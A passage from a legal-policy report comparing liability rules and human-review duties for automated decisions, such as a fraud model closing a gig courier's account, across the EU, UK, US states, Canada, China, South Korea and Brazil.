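The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. It counts software as a product and treats a company that develops software for its own use as a manufacturer, so a platform that built its own fraud model could be liable. English law is narrower. Clyde & Co report the Taskforce's view that standalone software mostly falls outside the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, although software built into a physical item, such as a smart fridge, may be covered.

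A claimant under the directive must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Outsiders can rarely prove that software is defective, so the directive helps claimants in two ways.

The first is disclosure. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes the product was defective.

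The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

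None of this helps the courier much, because the directive covers only certain kinds of harm:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except property used exclusively for work
- loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

The directive covers lost income only if it results from one of these harms. If the closure caused medically recognised depression that kept the courier from working, she could claim the earnings she lost through illness, provided she could show that the fraud model was defective. The directive does not cover the €1,800 by itself, nor would it cover a refused loan or a stopped benefit.

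The directive matters more when people assist machines remotely. Suppose a delivery robot in Lyon sends its plan to cross a street to a remote assistant, employed by an outside contractor, for approval. A software fault has removed a pedestrian from the assistant's screen, the assistant approves the plan after a glance, and the robot breaks the pedestrian's leg. The manufacturer is liable for the injury and the resulting loss of wages. Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission does not reduce that liability, so the assistant's carelessness does not lower the amount the manufacturer owes.

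The result changes if the screen showed the pedestrian clearly and the assistant approved anyway. The manufacturer could then argue that the robot was safe when paired with a competent assistant. The pedestrian could reply that courts must consider how people will foreseeably use a product, and that decades of research on automation bias make hasty approval foreseeable. This seems a good argument, but no court has yet considered it.

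The directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, so a fraud model sold in 2025 remains under the old rules. EU countries must also write the directive into national law by that date, and many are late. In late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. France and Ireland, the countries of the courier and the platform, had taken only initial steps. By late November, neither Austria nor Bulgaria had put a bill before parliament, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). Claimants normally cannot invoke a directive against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline they may have to wait for the new rules.

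A companion law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, would have dealt with negligence by helping claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and link a company's fault to an AI system's output. The European Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025. This affected reviewed decisions less than fully automated ones. According to a recital, the proposal did not need to cover harm from a human decision that an AI system had merely informed, because such harm is no harder to trace than any other. That reasoning does not account for a reviewer who sees only a score, since her click is very little evidence of why the account was closed.

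### Discrimination and the software supplier

In the United States, Britain and the EU, discrimination law covers rules that look neutral but put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. Americans call this disparate impact and Europeans call it indirect discrimination. Claimants do not have to prove intent, so a reviewer's good faith is no defence if the results remain skewed, as they did in the Joint Research Centre's experiment with recruiters and bankers.

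Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from citing the use of AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the supplier is liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. He says rejections often came within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* explains Mobley's theory: Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday.

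In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. She read the complaint as describing software that was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling established that a supplier can be an agent, but not whether Workday was one. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* reports that the court emphasised Mobley's allegation of fully automated decisions without meaningful human oversight.

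In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join Mobley's age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard Mobley met as a low bar. More than 15,000 people have joined. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reports that by the start of July 2026 the judge had largely refused another request to dismiss the case.

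Workday's latest defence relies on the humans in the loop. On 10 November 2026 it asked the judge to break up the age group and to reject wider group claims over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject, so the court would have to examine agency job by job. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

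Chang, by contrast, argues that the recruiters' power to override the software helps to make Workday an agent of its customers. An agent acts subject to someone else's control. Workday's customers cannot inspect how its software ranks people, but in Chang's view they keep enough control because they can reconfigure the software, switch features off or overrule it in individual cases.

Both arguments can be partly right, because they concern different things. The case depends on evidence of what recruiters did. Workday's rankings would be decisive if recruiters could overrule the software but never opened the files. It would be much harder to prove that a ranking lost anyone a job if the recruiter had read every application before seeing it. Workday says the applicants report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not. Equal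 rejection rates would weaken the claim, but a list of unsuccessful applicants cannot establish those rates.

For Chang, whether the law covers a supplier would depend on how much weight its output carries in the decision. The law would not cover a company that only stores applications but could cover one that ranks them. The developer of the couriers' fraud score resembles the company that ranks applications. But Title VII protects employees and job applicants, so a self-employed courier in Los Angeles would first have to show that it covers her.

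### When a public authority decides

If an official approves a software recommendation to stop someone's benefit, that person can ask a court for judicial review, which examines whether a public authority acted lawfully. In England, an official who saw only a risk score when they could have opened the claimant's file may have breached the *Tameside* duty to make reasonable inquiries. The court can examine the official's inquiries, but the official's involvement does not prove that those inquiries were adequate.

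The claimant must usually start a judicial review within three months. A successful claimant normally gets a new decision, but the authority can lawfully reach the same result after considering the case properly. An unlawful decision does not in itself entitle anyone to compensation. Judicial review is therefore more suitable for getting a benefit restored than for getting damages for the months without it.

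### How contracts move the loss

Suppose 100 couriers win €1,800 each from the platform, €180,000 in total. The platform's contract with the developer makes the platform responsible for testing and human oversight, and limits the developer's liability to €20,000. Its contract with the outsourcing company includes an indemnity, a promise to repay the platform for losses due to "reviewer error". A reviewer confirmed every closure, so the platform can try to reclaim the whole amount from the outsourcing company. That company will reply that the platform chose the screen and the seven-minute limit, and a court will have to decide what "reviewer error" means.

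In this way, human review can shift the loss from the companies that designed the system to the company that supplied the reviewers. The couriers can still sue whoever wronged them, because companies cannot sign away the rights of someone outside their contract. The Product Liability Directive also forbids manufacturers from using a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person. But a courier who wins against an insolvent contractor may receive nothing.

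In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in September that AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers. The committee considers deployers to be often less powerful than developers and less able to identify risks or prevent harm. It wants a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. The Taskforce described contracts as the main way to allocate liability, and the committee objects to how powerful companies use them.

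The committee's finding fits a small council that buys a benefits system on a large developer's standard terms better than it fits the delivery platform, which sets the threshold and the staffing and can readily prevent wrongful closures. In the platform's case, the weaker party is more likely to be the contractor. A rule that moved all liability back to developers would free the platform from liability, even though its choices left reviewers with seven minutes per case.

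### Whether penalties improve review

Critics argue that penalizing reviewers for mistakes can make them follow the machine rather than take more care. Suppose the contractor fines reviewers the same amount for wrongly confirming a flag as for wrongly rejecting one. It discovers only 10% of wrongly confirmed flags, because few couriers appeal, but 50% of wrongly rejected flags, because dishonest couriers get caught again.

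If a reviewer thinks the flag is wrong with probability *p*, her risk of a fine is 0.1*p* if she confirms it and 0.5(1 − *p*) if she rejects it. Rejecting is safer only when *p* is above about 83%. A reviewer who is 70% sure that a courier is honest is therefore less likely to be fined if she closes the account. Doubling the fines would not change the 83% threshold, but it would give her a stronger incentive to choose the safer option for herself.

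The argument assumes that reviewers respond to fines, that they cannot easily become more certain, and that employers discover one kind of mistake more often than the other. It depends most on the last assumption. If the contractor investigated a random sample of confirmed and rejected flags, and so found both mistakes equally often, the reviewer's safest choice would be the one she thought more likely to be right. The contractor could also penalise her for ignoring the map rather than for a wrong result, which is often outside her control.

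Htin illustrates a related worry with social workers who use predictive software. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, and for the bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Being blamed either way may make the job miserable without pushing decisions in either direction. Htin does not measure how penalties affect accuracy, so the case against penalties rests mainly on reasoning about incentives.

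Penalties on companies raise a different problem, which *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models mathematically. A client cannot easily tell whether a supplier's reviewers are capable. A supplier could prove its confidence by promising a large payment if its work fails, since a supplier whose reviewers check the work in name only could not afford the same promise. To compensate the client on average, the payment must be at least 1/*θ* times the loss, where *θ* is the probability of proving a failure. If the client can prove only half of all failures, for example, the payment must be at least twice the loss.

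Courts limit such promises. Since a 2015 ruling, English courts have refused to enforce a payment that is out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest. Bauer sees a circle here: courts will enforce large payments only if they recognise an interest in keeping capable human reviewers, but in the model that interest exists only if large payments are enforceable. If *m* is the multiple of the loss that companies expect courts to enforce, and *F*(*m*) the share of cases in which a promise of that size would be credible, the next expected multiple is

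*m*′ = 1 + *λF*(*m*)

where *λ* is the most that courts will add to ordinary compensation. With *λ* set at 3 for England, expectations that start above 1.77 rise to 4 times the loss, and those that start below it fall to 1. At 1, no such promise is credible, and clients have no contractual way to tell real review from nominal review.

Bauer's model shows a danger in setting penalties too low, and it concerns firms rather than individual reviewers. A proof checker has verified the model's core logic, but its conclusions depend on Bauer's assumptions. The model assumes that courts recognise the interest either fully or not at all. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, chose the numbers from legal sources rather than estimating them from contracts, and knows of no court that has recognised such an interest.

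### Whom the courier can sue

The Paris courier's best claim is against the platform, because she has a contract with it. If the contract allows the platform to close her account only for fraud, she must prove that there was no fraud and that she lost earnings because of the closure. If it allows closure on reasonable suspicion, closing her account because of a mistaken flag may not be a breach.

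The GDPR gives her a separate right to compensation. She must prove that the platform broke data protection rules, that she suffered damage and that the breach caused the damage. A rubber-stamped closure could be such a breach, because it is a solely automated decision that the platform may have taken without the required safeguards. The platform then escapes liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible. In a 2024 case against juris, a German legal database company, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company cannot escape liability merely by blaming a person who acted under its authority. Blaming the reviewer would therefore probably do little to help the platform.

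| Defendant | Claim | What the courier must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Breach of contract | A closure that the terms did not allow, and lost earnings | Terms that allow closure on suspicion |
| Platform | Compensation under the GDPR | A breach of data protection rules that caused her loss | The companies hold the evidence about the review |
| Contractor | Negligence, its own or the reviewer's | A duty of care, carelessness and resulting loss | The reviewer may have done all she could |
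| Developer | Negligence | The same, for the design of the score or screen | The developer had no dealings with her |
| Developer | Product liability | A defect that caused a listed kind of harm | Lost income alone is not on the list |

She could also sue the reviewer personally, but she doesn't know the reviewer's name and would be unlikely to recover much.

Whichever claim the courier chooses, she has to show that the fault in the review caused her €1,800 loss. The restaurant's handover times would be her best evidence, because they show both that the flag was wrong and that a reviewer who had asked for them would have rejected it. If the restaurant has deleted them, even proof of a ten-second review may not be enough, since the platform can argue that a careful reviewer would also have closed the account. In *AI liability*, A&O Shearman expects evidence and causation to be central to AI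 disputes in England too, and recommends that companies keep records as a safeguard. Those records could also help the courier win her case if they show that nobody opened the map.

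## How the duty of human review differs between countries

The Paris courier's claim for €1,800 is stronger if the law entitled her to a proper human review. Some countries require a person to make the decision. Others allow a machine to make it, and a courier can then ask for a person to review it or, in some places, only object to the automation.

The EU has three overlapping laws. The GDPR covers automated decisions of every kind, the AI Act covers systems that it classes as high-risk, and the Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who work through apps, including the self-employed. Britain's own version of the GDPR rule took effect in February 2026. California's rules are in its privacy agency's regulations and in SB 947, a law on automated discipline and dismissal that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Colorado has a privacy act and a new law on automated decisions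 that has not yet taken effect. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments but not companies. In China, South Korea and Brazil, the main rules are in data protection statutes.

| Law | Must a person decide beforehand? | Must a person review on request? | Who owes the duty | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 (in force) | Yes, unless a contract, a law or explicit consent allows automation | Yes, if automation rests on contract or consent | Deployer | Authority and competence, under regulators' guidelines |
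| EU: Platform Work Directive (national laws due 2 December 2026) | Yes, to restrict, suspend or close an account | Yes, with an answer within two weeks | Platform | Competence, training and authority |
| EU: AI Act (high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028) | No, apart from some biometric matches | No | Developer and deployer | Competence, training, authority and support |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D (in force) | Usually not | Yes, if the decision was solely automated | Deployer | No test in the statute; criteria in draft guidance |
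| California privacy regulations (from 1 January 2027) | No | Only if the business offers an appeal in place of an opt-out | Deployer | Authority, and knowledge of how to interpret the output |
| California: SB 947 (from 1 July 2027) | Yes, to discipline or dismiss an employee | No | Employer | No test |
| Colorado Privacy Act (in force) | No, but consumers can opt out of some profiling | No | Deployer | Authority and real consideration of the data, if the company wants to refuse an opt-out |
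| Canada: federal directive (in force) | Yes, at the two higher impact levels | Only through existing appeal rights | Federal department | Training that increases with the impact level |
| China: Personal Information Protection Law (in force) | No | No, but people can refuse a solely automated decision | Deployer | No test |
| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act (in force) | No | Sometimes | Deployer | No test in the statute |
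| Brazil: General Data Protection Law (in force) | No | A review, but not necessarily by a person | Deployer | No test |

### Before the decision or after it

Suppose ten of the platform's 200 daily flags concern honest couriers. If a person must spend 21 minutes on every flag before an account closes, review takes 70 hours a day. Reviewers who catch 40% of wrong flags keep four honest couriers from losing a day's work. If accounts instead close automatically and 20 couriers ask for a review, five of them honest, review takes seven hours. The reviewers might restore four of those five accounts, because a courier who complains can send in the restaurant's receipts.

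The platform corrects the same number of mistakes with a tenth of the work. But the four couriers were off the app while they waited, and the five honest couriers who never asked for a review are still off it. The result depends heavily on how many honest people ask, so review on request works badly for people who do not know they can.

Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The rule is stricter than the GDPR's because a platform cannot avoid it by relying on a contract or the worker's consent. It also covers temporary suspensions, which Uber's systems imposed automatically in the Dutch case. Under Article 11, the worker can then request a review of the decision, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

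The directive does not define what it means for a human being to "take" a decision. A platform could argue that a ten-second click is enough, but a court would probably reject that argument if it also considered the directive's staffing rule, which requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them. Courts have had no time to settle the question, because national laws were due only on 2 December 2026.

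In Britain, a company may usually make a decision by machine before any human reviews it. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the British reform as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A company that makes a significant decision solely by machine must tell the person affected, let them comment on the decision and contest it, and provide human intervention if they want it.

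These safeguards apply only when no human was meaningfully involved. A London courier whose account was closed after a careful but mistaken human review therefore has no right under these articles to a second review. The GDPR has the same gap. The Platform Work Directive closes it by allowing workers to request a review of decisions that an automated system only supported.

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the timing of human review depends on the decision's likely effects. A department first completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places its system at one of four levels. The system may decide alone at the two lower levels, where effects are at most moderate and probably reversible, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. A system that sorts applications for a small training grant might belong at a lower level, and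 a system that ends disability payments might belong at a higher level.

This is a sensible way to ration reviewers' time, but the level depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do, not on how well people correct the machine. Even in a high-impact programme, reviewers can make a very accurate system's decisions worse, and a department would notice only if it measured the reviewers' performance.

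### Who must make review possible

The Manila reviewer cannot add restaurant records to her own screen. Most of the laws in the table place the duty on the organisation that takes the decision, which may not have designed the screen either. The AI Act also places duties on the developer. Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk system must build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, reverse a result and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign suitable people to oversee it.

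The courier's fraud score would count as high-risk because the Act's list includes systems for ending work-related contracts and for monitoring people who work under them, whether or not they are employees. A screen that shows only a score of 0.86 and two buttons would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, because it gives the reviewer no way to interpret the score.

But the AI Act does not require a person to approve each closure or reconsider it if the courier complains. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for some policing and border work.

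The EU has also postponed these duties. Parliament backed a package containing the delay in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council approved it later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*). A private platform that starts using its fraud model before December 2027 stays outside the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the model's design.

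South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it requires companies that develop "high-impact" AI, or offer services based on it, to have people manage and supervise it. High-impact uses include hiring and loan screening.

Only the Platform Work Directive protects the people who oversee automated systems. A platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing that job, which includes overriding automated decisions. This addresses the problem in the Polish job centres, where managers discouraged overrides. It is less clear whether the protection covers someone who only confirms flags for an outside contractor.

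### Corroboration in California

SB 947 forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system when disciplining or dismissing a worker. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, a person must corroborate it. The employer may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, 2026) described the bill as the first of its kind in the United States.

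The word "corroborate" allows a superficial review. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the reviewer can use either the data behind the output or other relevant information. If a courier employed in Los Angeles took twice the estimated time on trips because a restaurant caused delays, a reviewer could corroborate the courier's score from the same GPS records without learning the cause. The statute mentions witness interviews and personnel files as further evidence, but does not require the reviewer to use any of it.

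A good reviewer could decide that the score is incomplete without the restaurant's times, and the employer could then not use it. But SB 947 does not require the reviewer to have any training or even enough time to do the review. SmarterArticles (2026) objects in *No Robo Bosses Act* that the reviewer must check the machine's work with the machine's own numbers. This is true of the minimum the law requires, though an employer that does only the minimum risks having a regulator call the output misleading.

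Under SB 947, once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make a decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the law. Without this rule, an employer might say that the system's score was only one factor among many, which an outsider could hardly disprove. The Amsterdam appeal court reached a similar result when it held Uber's missing explanations against the company.

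Only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce this rule, not employees. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so an employer that skipped the check for 100 dismissals might owe $50,000. A court can add punitive damages and legal fees. A union can waive the law in a collective agreement that provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

### Colorado's two laws

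Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026), so neither law applies in December 2026. The senator who sponsored both told reporters that the first was "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

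EPIC, an American privacy group, explains that the new law will let people obtain human review and reconsideration of some adverse decisions. Many industries are exempt, and only the attorney general can enforce it. The law covers automated tools that "materially influence" a decision, so a company cannot avoid it just by adding a competent reviewer, as it can under California's privacy regulations.

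For now, Colorado's privacy act lets residents opt out of profiling that feeds into important decisions, such as those about loans and housing. A company can refuse the request if a person with the power to change the result gave the data real consideration. The act does not protect people acting in a commercial or employment capacity, so a courier in Denver could not use it to challenge an account closure.

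### The EU's pending change to Article 22

Under the GDPR, a company can automate a significant decision if this is "necessary" for a contract, a word regulators read narrowly. Their 2017 guidelines accept automation where an employer receives tens of thousands of job applications, too many for people to realistically sort. A platform with 200 flags a day and ten reviewers can hardly argue that human review is impractical.

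In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen this rule as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would have rewritten the article as a list of cases in which automation is permitted, and would have treated an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank could then automate all its loan decisions, even if it could easily have a person look at each application. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention afterwards, which would bring the EU closer to the British model for contracts.

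The member states resisted part of this. A Council draft dropped the restructuring of Article 22, which EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again gives people a right "not to be subject to" solely automated decisions. But its explanatory recital keeps the Commission's point that a company may automate a decision that a human could have taken. It adds that the company should choose the less intrusive of two equally effective automated methods. Restoring the wording of the right would therefore change little for the loan applicant.

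Supporters of the reform are dissatisfied for a different reason. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that much of the wider package had moved from the binding articles into recitals and regulators' guidance, which can influence how courts read a law but do not bind them as the articles do.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The May draft is five months older, so it indicates the direction of the talks but not the final wording. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position and that Parliament is expected to settle its own in February 2027. The two institutions can negotiate only after that. Parliament has much to resolve. *Ranking* (noyb, 2026) counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on data protection and online privacy, and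 *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) described Parliament's political camps in October as still far apart.

The amendment would not remove the courier's protection under the Platform Work Directive, which requires a human decision even where Article 22 permits an automated one. The amendment matters more to people who apply for loans or insurance, because no comparable law specifically protects them.

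### Refusal in China, South Korea and Brazil

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their interests, and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. On paper, this right is broader than the GDPR's because it has no exceptions for contracts or consent. But the article does not specify whether a person must decide the case again after a refusal, or how soon.

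South Korean law is clearer about what happens when someone refuses a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. The company must normally stop applying the decision or have a person process the case again. But people cannot refuse a decision that is necessary to perform their contract, or one based on their consent or a specific legal provision. A platform in Seoul would argue that fraud checks are part of its contract with the courier. If that argument succeeded, she would have a right to an explanation but could not refuse the decision.

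Brazil's law gives people a right to have a solely automated decision reviewed, but does not specify who or what must review it. The original 2018 text required the reviewer to be a natural person. The government removed that requirement, Congress restored a version of it in 2019, and President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it. He argued that human review would make many business models unworkable, especially for start-ups, and would reduce the supply of credit. A Brazilian lender can therefore argue that running a loan application through a second model counts as a review. An AI bill that the Senate approved in December 2024 included a right to request human review.

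### One closure in three cities

Suppose the platform closes the accounts of three self-employed couriers, one each in Paris, London and Los Angeles, on 7 December 2026. In each case, a reviewer in Manila clicked "confirm" after ten seconds without opening the map.

In Paris, the GDPR protects the courier because it protects individuals whatever their employment status. The law treats the closure as solely automated, and the platform must show that one of the GDPR's exceptions applies. The Platform Work Directive also covers the self-employed, and it requires a human decision, with no such exception. But if French law does not yet contain the directive's rules, she normally cannot enforce them against a private company.

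The Platform Work Directive's right to request a review excludes self-employed people who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms, which has its own complaints procedure. Whether a courier is a business user may depend on whether she sells a service to the diner or only works for the platform. The Council's May draft would repeal much of the regulation but keep its complaints rules for now, because other laws, including the directive, refer to them.

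The London courier is also covered, because British data protection law does not depend on employment status. The platform may close her account automatically if it provides the required safeguards, so the closure can be lawful even if a person did no more than click. She can ask for a person to review her case and can submit the restaurant's receipts. She probably cannot claim unfair dismissal, because only employees can. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that Deliveroo's riders, who were free to send a substitute, were not in an employment relationship for the purposes of trade union rights.

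The Los Angeles courier has the least protection on that Monday. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions do not take effect until January, and SB 947 does not take effect until July. She is covered by Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020. It treats most app-based drivers and couriers as independent contractors. It requires companies to offer an appeals process when they terminate a contract, but does not require a human to hear the appeal.

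If the platform closes her account in January instead, the privacy regulations will cover her because they extend to "independent contracting opportunities". The platform must either let her opt out of the automated decision or let her appeal to a person who understands the system's output and can overturn the result. These duties apply only because the ten-second click does not count as human involvement.

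SB 947 will probably never help her. It protects "employees", whom it defines as people an employer engages, suffers or permits to work. A lawyer could argue that this definition includes her, but Proposition 22 and the bill's history both suggest otherwise. An earlier version covered independent contractors, according to a California Legislature analysis (2026). CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators later replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed "deactivation", the usual word for closing a gig worker's account, from most of the bill. It remains in one sentence about proof, probably by oversight. Legislators also removed workers' right to sue.

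### Why the rules differ

Meg Leta Jones, in *The right to a human in the loop* (2017), attributes the difference between Europe and the United States to different views of how automation affects people. European lawmakers treated fully automated judgements as a threat to dignity. In 1978, France forbade officials and private bodies to judge a person's behaviour solely on the basis of an automated profile, and an EU directive followed in 1995. Jones finds that US lawmakers encouraged full automation because they considered computers fair and objective.

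American credit rules let lenders use an applicant's age in a statistically sound scoring system, provided that it does not count against older people. They restrict the use of age more tightly when a loan officer relies on personal judgement. The assumption is that a loan officer is more likely to be prejudiced than a scoring system.

Dignity can justify human review even where a machine makes no more mistakes than a person would. On this view, a courier about to lose her living is owed another person's attention. This is harder to reconcile with the GDPR's exceptions, since if a machine's judgement degrades her, it is odd that a contract the platform wrote can make it acceptable. The argument from dignity also requires the review to be careful, because a reviewer who closes her account without opening the file shows her little respect.

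California's privacy regulations rely more on consumer choice. They treat automated decisions somewhat like the sale of personal data, as something an informed customer may decline. This suits people who can take their business elsewhere. But a courier who depends on one app may worry that opting out of fraud detection will make her look like a fraudster. The business can also offer her an appeal instead of letting her opt out.

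The Canadian directive draws on administrative fairness, the principle that officials must hear the people they decide about, give reasons and take more care when more is at stake. This principle explains the directive's four levels. It also explains why the directive does not help a courier in Toronto, for example, since companies do not normally owe their customers the procedures that a government owes its citizens.

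Bolsonaro's veto is the clearest example of the argument from innovation. In the earlier example, reviewing every flag took 63 more hours a day than reviewing complaints, which would cost the platform €504 at €8 an hour. But if each of the four restored couriers waited two weeks and lost €600 a week, together they lost €4,800. Review on request was cheaper for the platform because the couriers bore the cost of waiting. For decisions about €5 vouchers, reviewing every flag would cost more than the mistakes it prevented, so the innovation argument is a good reason to exempt small decisions but not account closures.

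Jones's contrast is less sharp than it was in 2017. Britain has moved towards automation, while California has started to require human involvement. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the union federation behind California's SB 947, made an American argument from dignity when she said the bill's purpose was "that bosses should have souls" (quoted in SmarterArticles). The two sides still differ in how much they protect people outside employment. A self-employed courier in Paris has a right to a human decision because the EU extended the rule to such workers, but one in Los Angeles does not because legislators removed them from the bill.

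### What the international texts settle

Countries have agreed on some general, non-binding principles. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021, under which people or legal entities must always remain responsible for what AI systems do. Humans may choose to hand over control in limited contexts, but machines should not make life-and-death decisions. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019 that call for human oversight suited to the context and for people to be able to challenge outputs that harm them.

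The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the countries that ratify it. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and countries outside Europe can also join the convention. The convention requires effective safeguards and remedies where an AI system significantly affects human rights. Its explanatory report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example.

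A country where nobody answers for an automated decision and nobody can contest it would not comply with these texts. The Parisian and British models both comply, since review can come before or after a closure. The texts set no standard of competence for the reviewer. The convention lets each country decide whether to apply its obligations directly to private companies or to deal with the risks in some other way. A courier could not rely on it to get her account back unless her country had passed a suitable law.

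### One standard or several

One argument for a single standard is that the same ten reviewers in Manila may handle flags from all three cities, and they will make more mistakes if the rules change with the courier's address. Couriers also have reason to object when the same click by a reviewer is unlawful in one city and acceptable in another. And if duties differ, a company can choose to be careful only where the law requires it.

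The courier platform has little reason to apply the strictest law everywhere, as some companies do for simplicity. Suppose 80 of its 200 daily flags come from Paris and 120 from London and Los Angeles. Reviewing all of them beforehand takes 70 hours. If the platform reviews only the Paris flags beforehand and waits for complaints elsewhere, and one courier in ten complains, it needs 28 hours for Paris and about four for the other two cities. Treating couriers differently by city saves more than half the work, so uniform treatment is unlikely to arise on its own.

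The evidence on human review is too mixed to show what a single worldwide standard should contain, or to justify one procedure for every decision. If Britain and France keep different rules for a few years, researchers could compare how many wrongful account closures couriers suffer in each country and how long they wait to get back to work. A worldwide rule adopted now would prevent that comparison. It would also probably be weak, since even within one country, Colorado and California both cut back their proposals under pressure.

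The effect of these rules also depends on local institutions. A right to sue is more useful where courts are quick and legal help is affordable, and a duty that a labour inspectorate enforces has little effect where there are few inspectors. California's shift of the burden of proof would help workers in most legal systems, but its ban on private lawsuits would seriously weaken their protection in a country without an active prosecutor.

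Countries have good reason to differ on when a person must step in and who enforces the duty, but little reason to differ on what the reviewer needs. A reviewer who lacks the relevant records or the authority to reject a flag serves no country's values. Countries could agree to require both as minimum conditions without agreeing on anything else in the table. SB 947 and the Brazilian law would both have to change to meet these conditions, and the platform would have to show reviewers in Manila the restaurant's handover times for couriers in all three cities.

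## Whose law applies when reviewers, companies and affected people are in different countries

The platform could show its Manila reviewers the restaurant's handover times when they review Paris couriers and hide those times when they review anyone else. Whether that is lawful depends on which countries' laws cover each closure. Even a law that covers a foreign company does little for a courier unless a court or regulator can take her case and make the company obey.

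### What connects a decision to a country

Five kinds of connection to a country commonly bring a decision under its law. Several can apply to the same decision, so the platform may have to follow several countries' laws at once.

| Link | A law that uses it | Result for the delivery platform |
|---|---|---|
| Where the company has an establishment | GDPR, Article 3 | The GDPR covers what the Irish company does with couriers' data, even if the work happens in Manila |
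| Where the affected person is | Platform Work Directive | The directive covers work done in Paris, and would do so if the platform moved to Texas |
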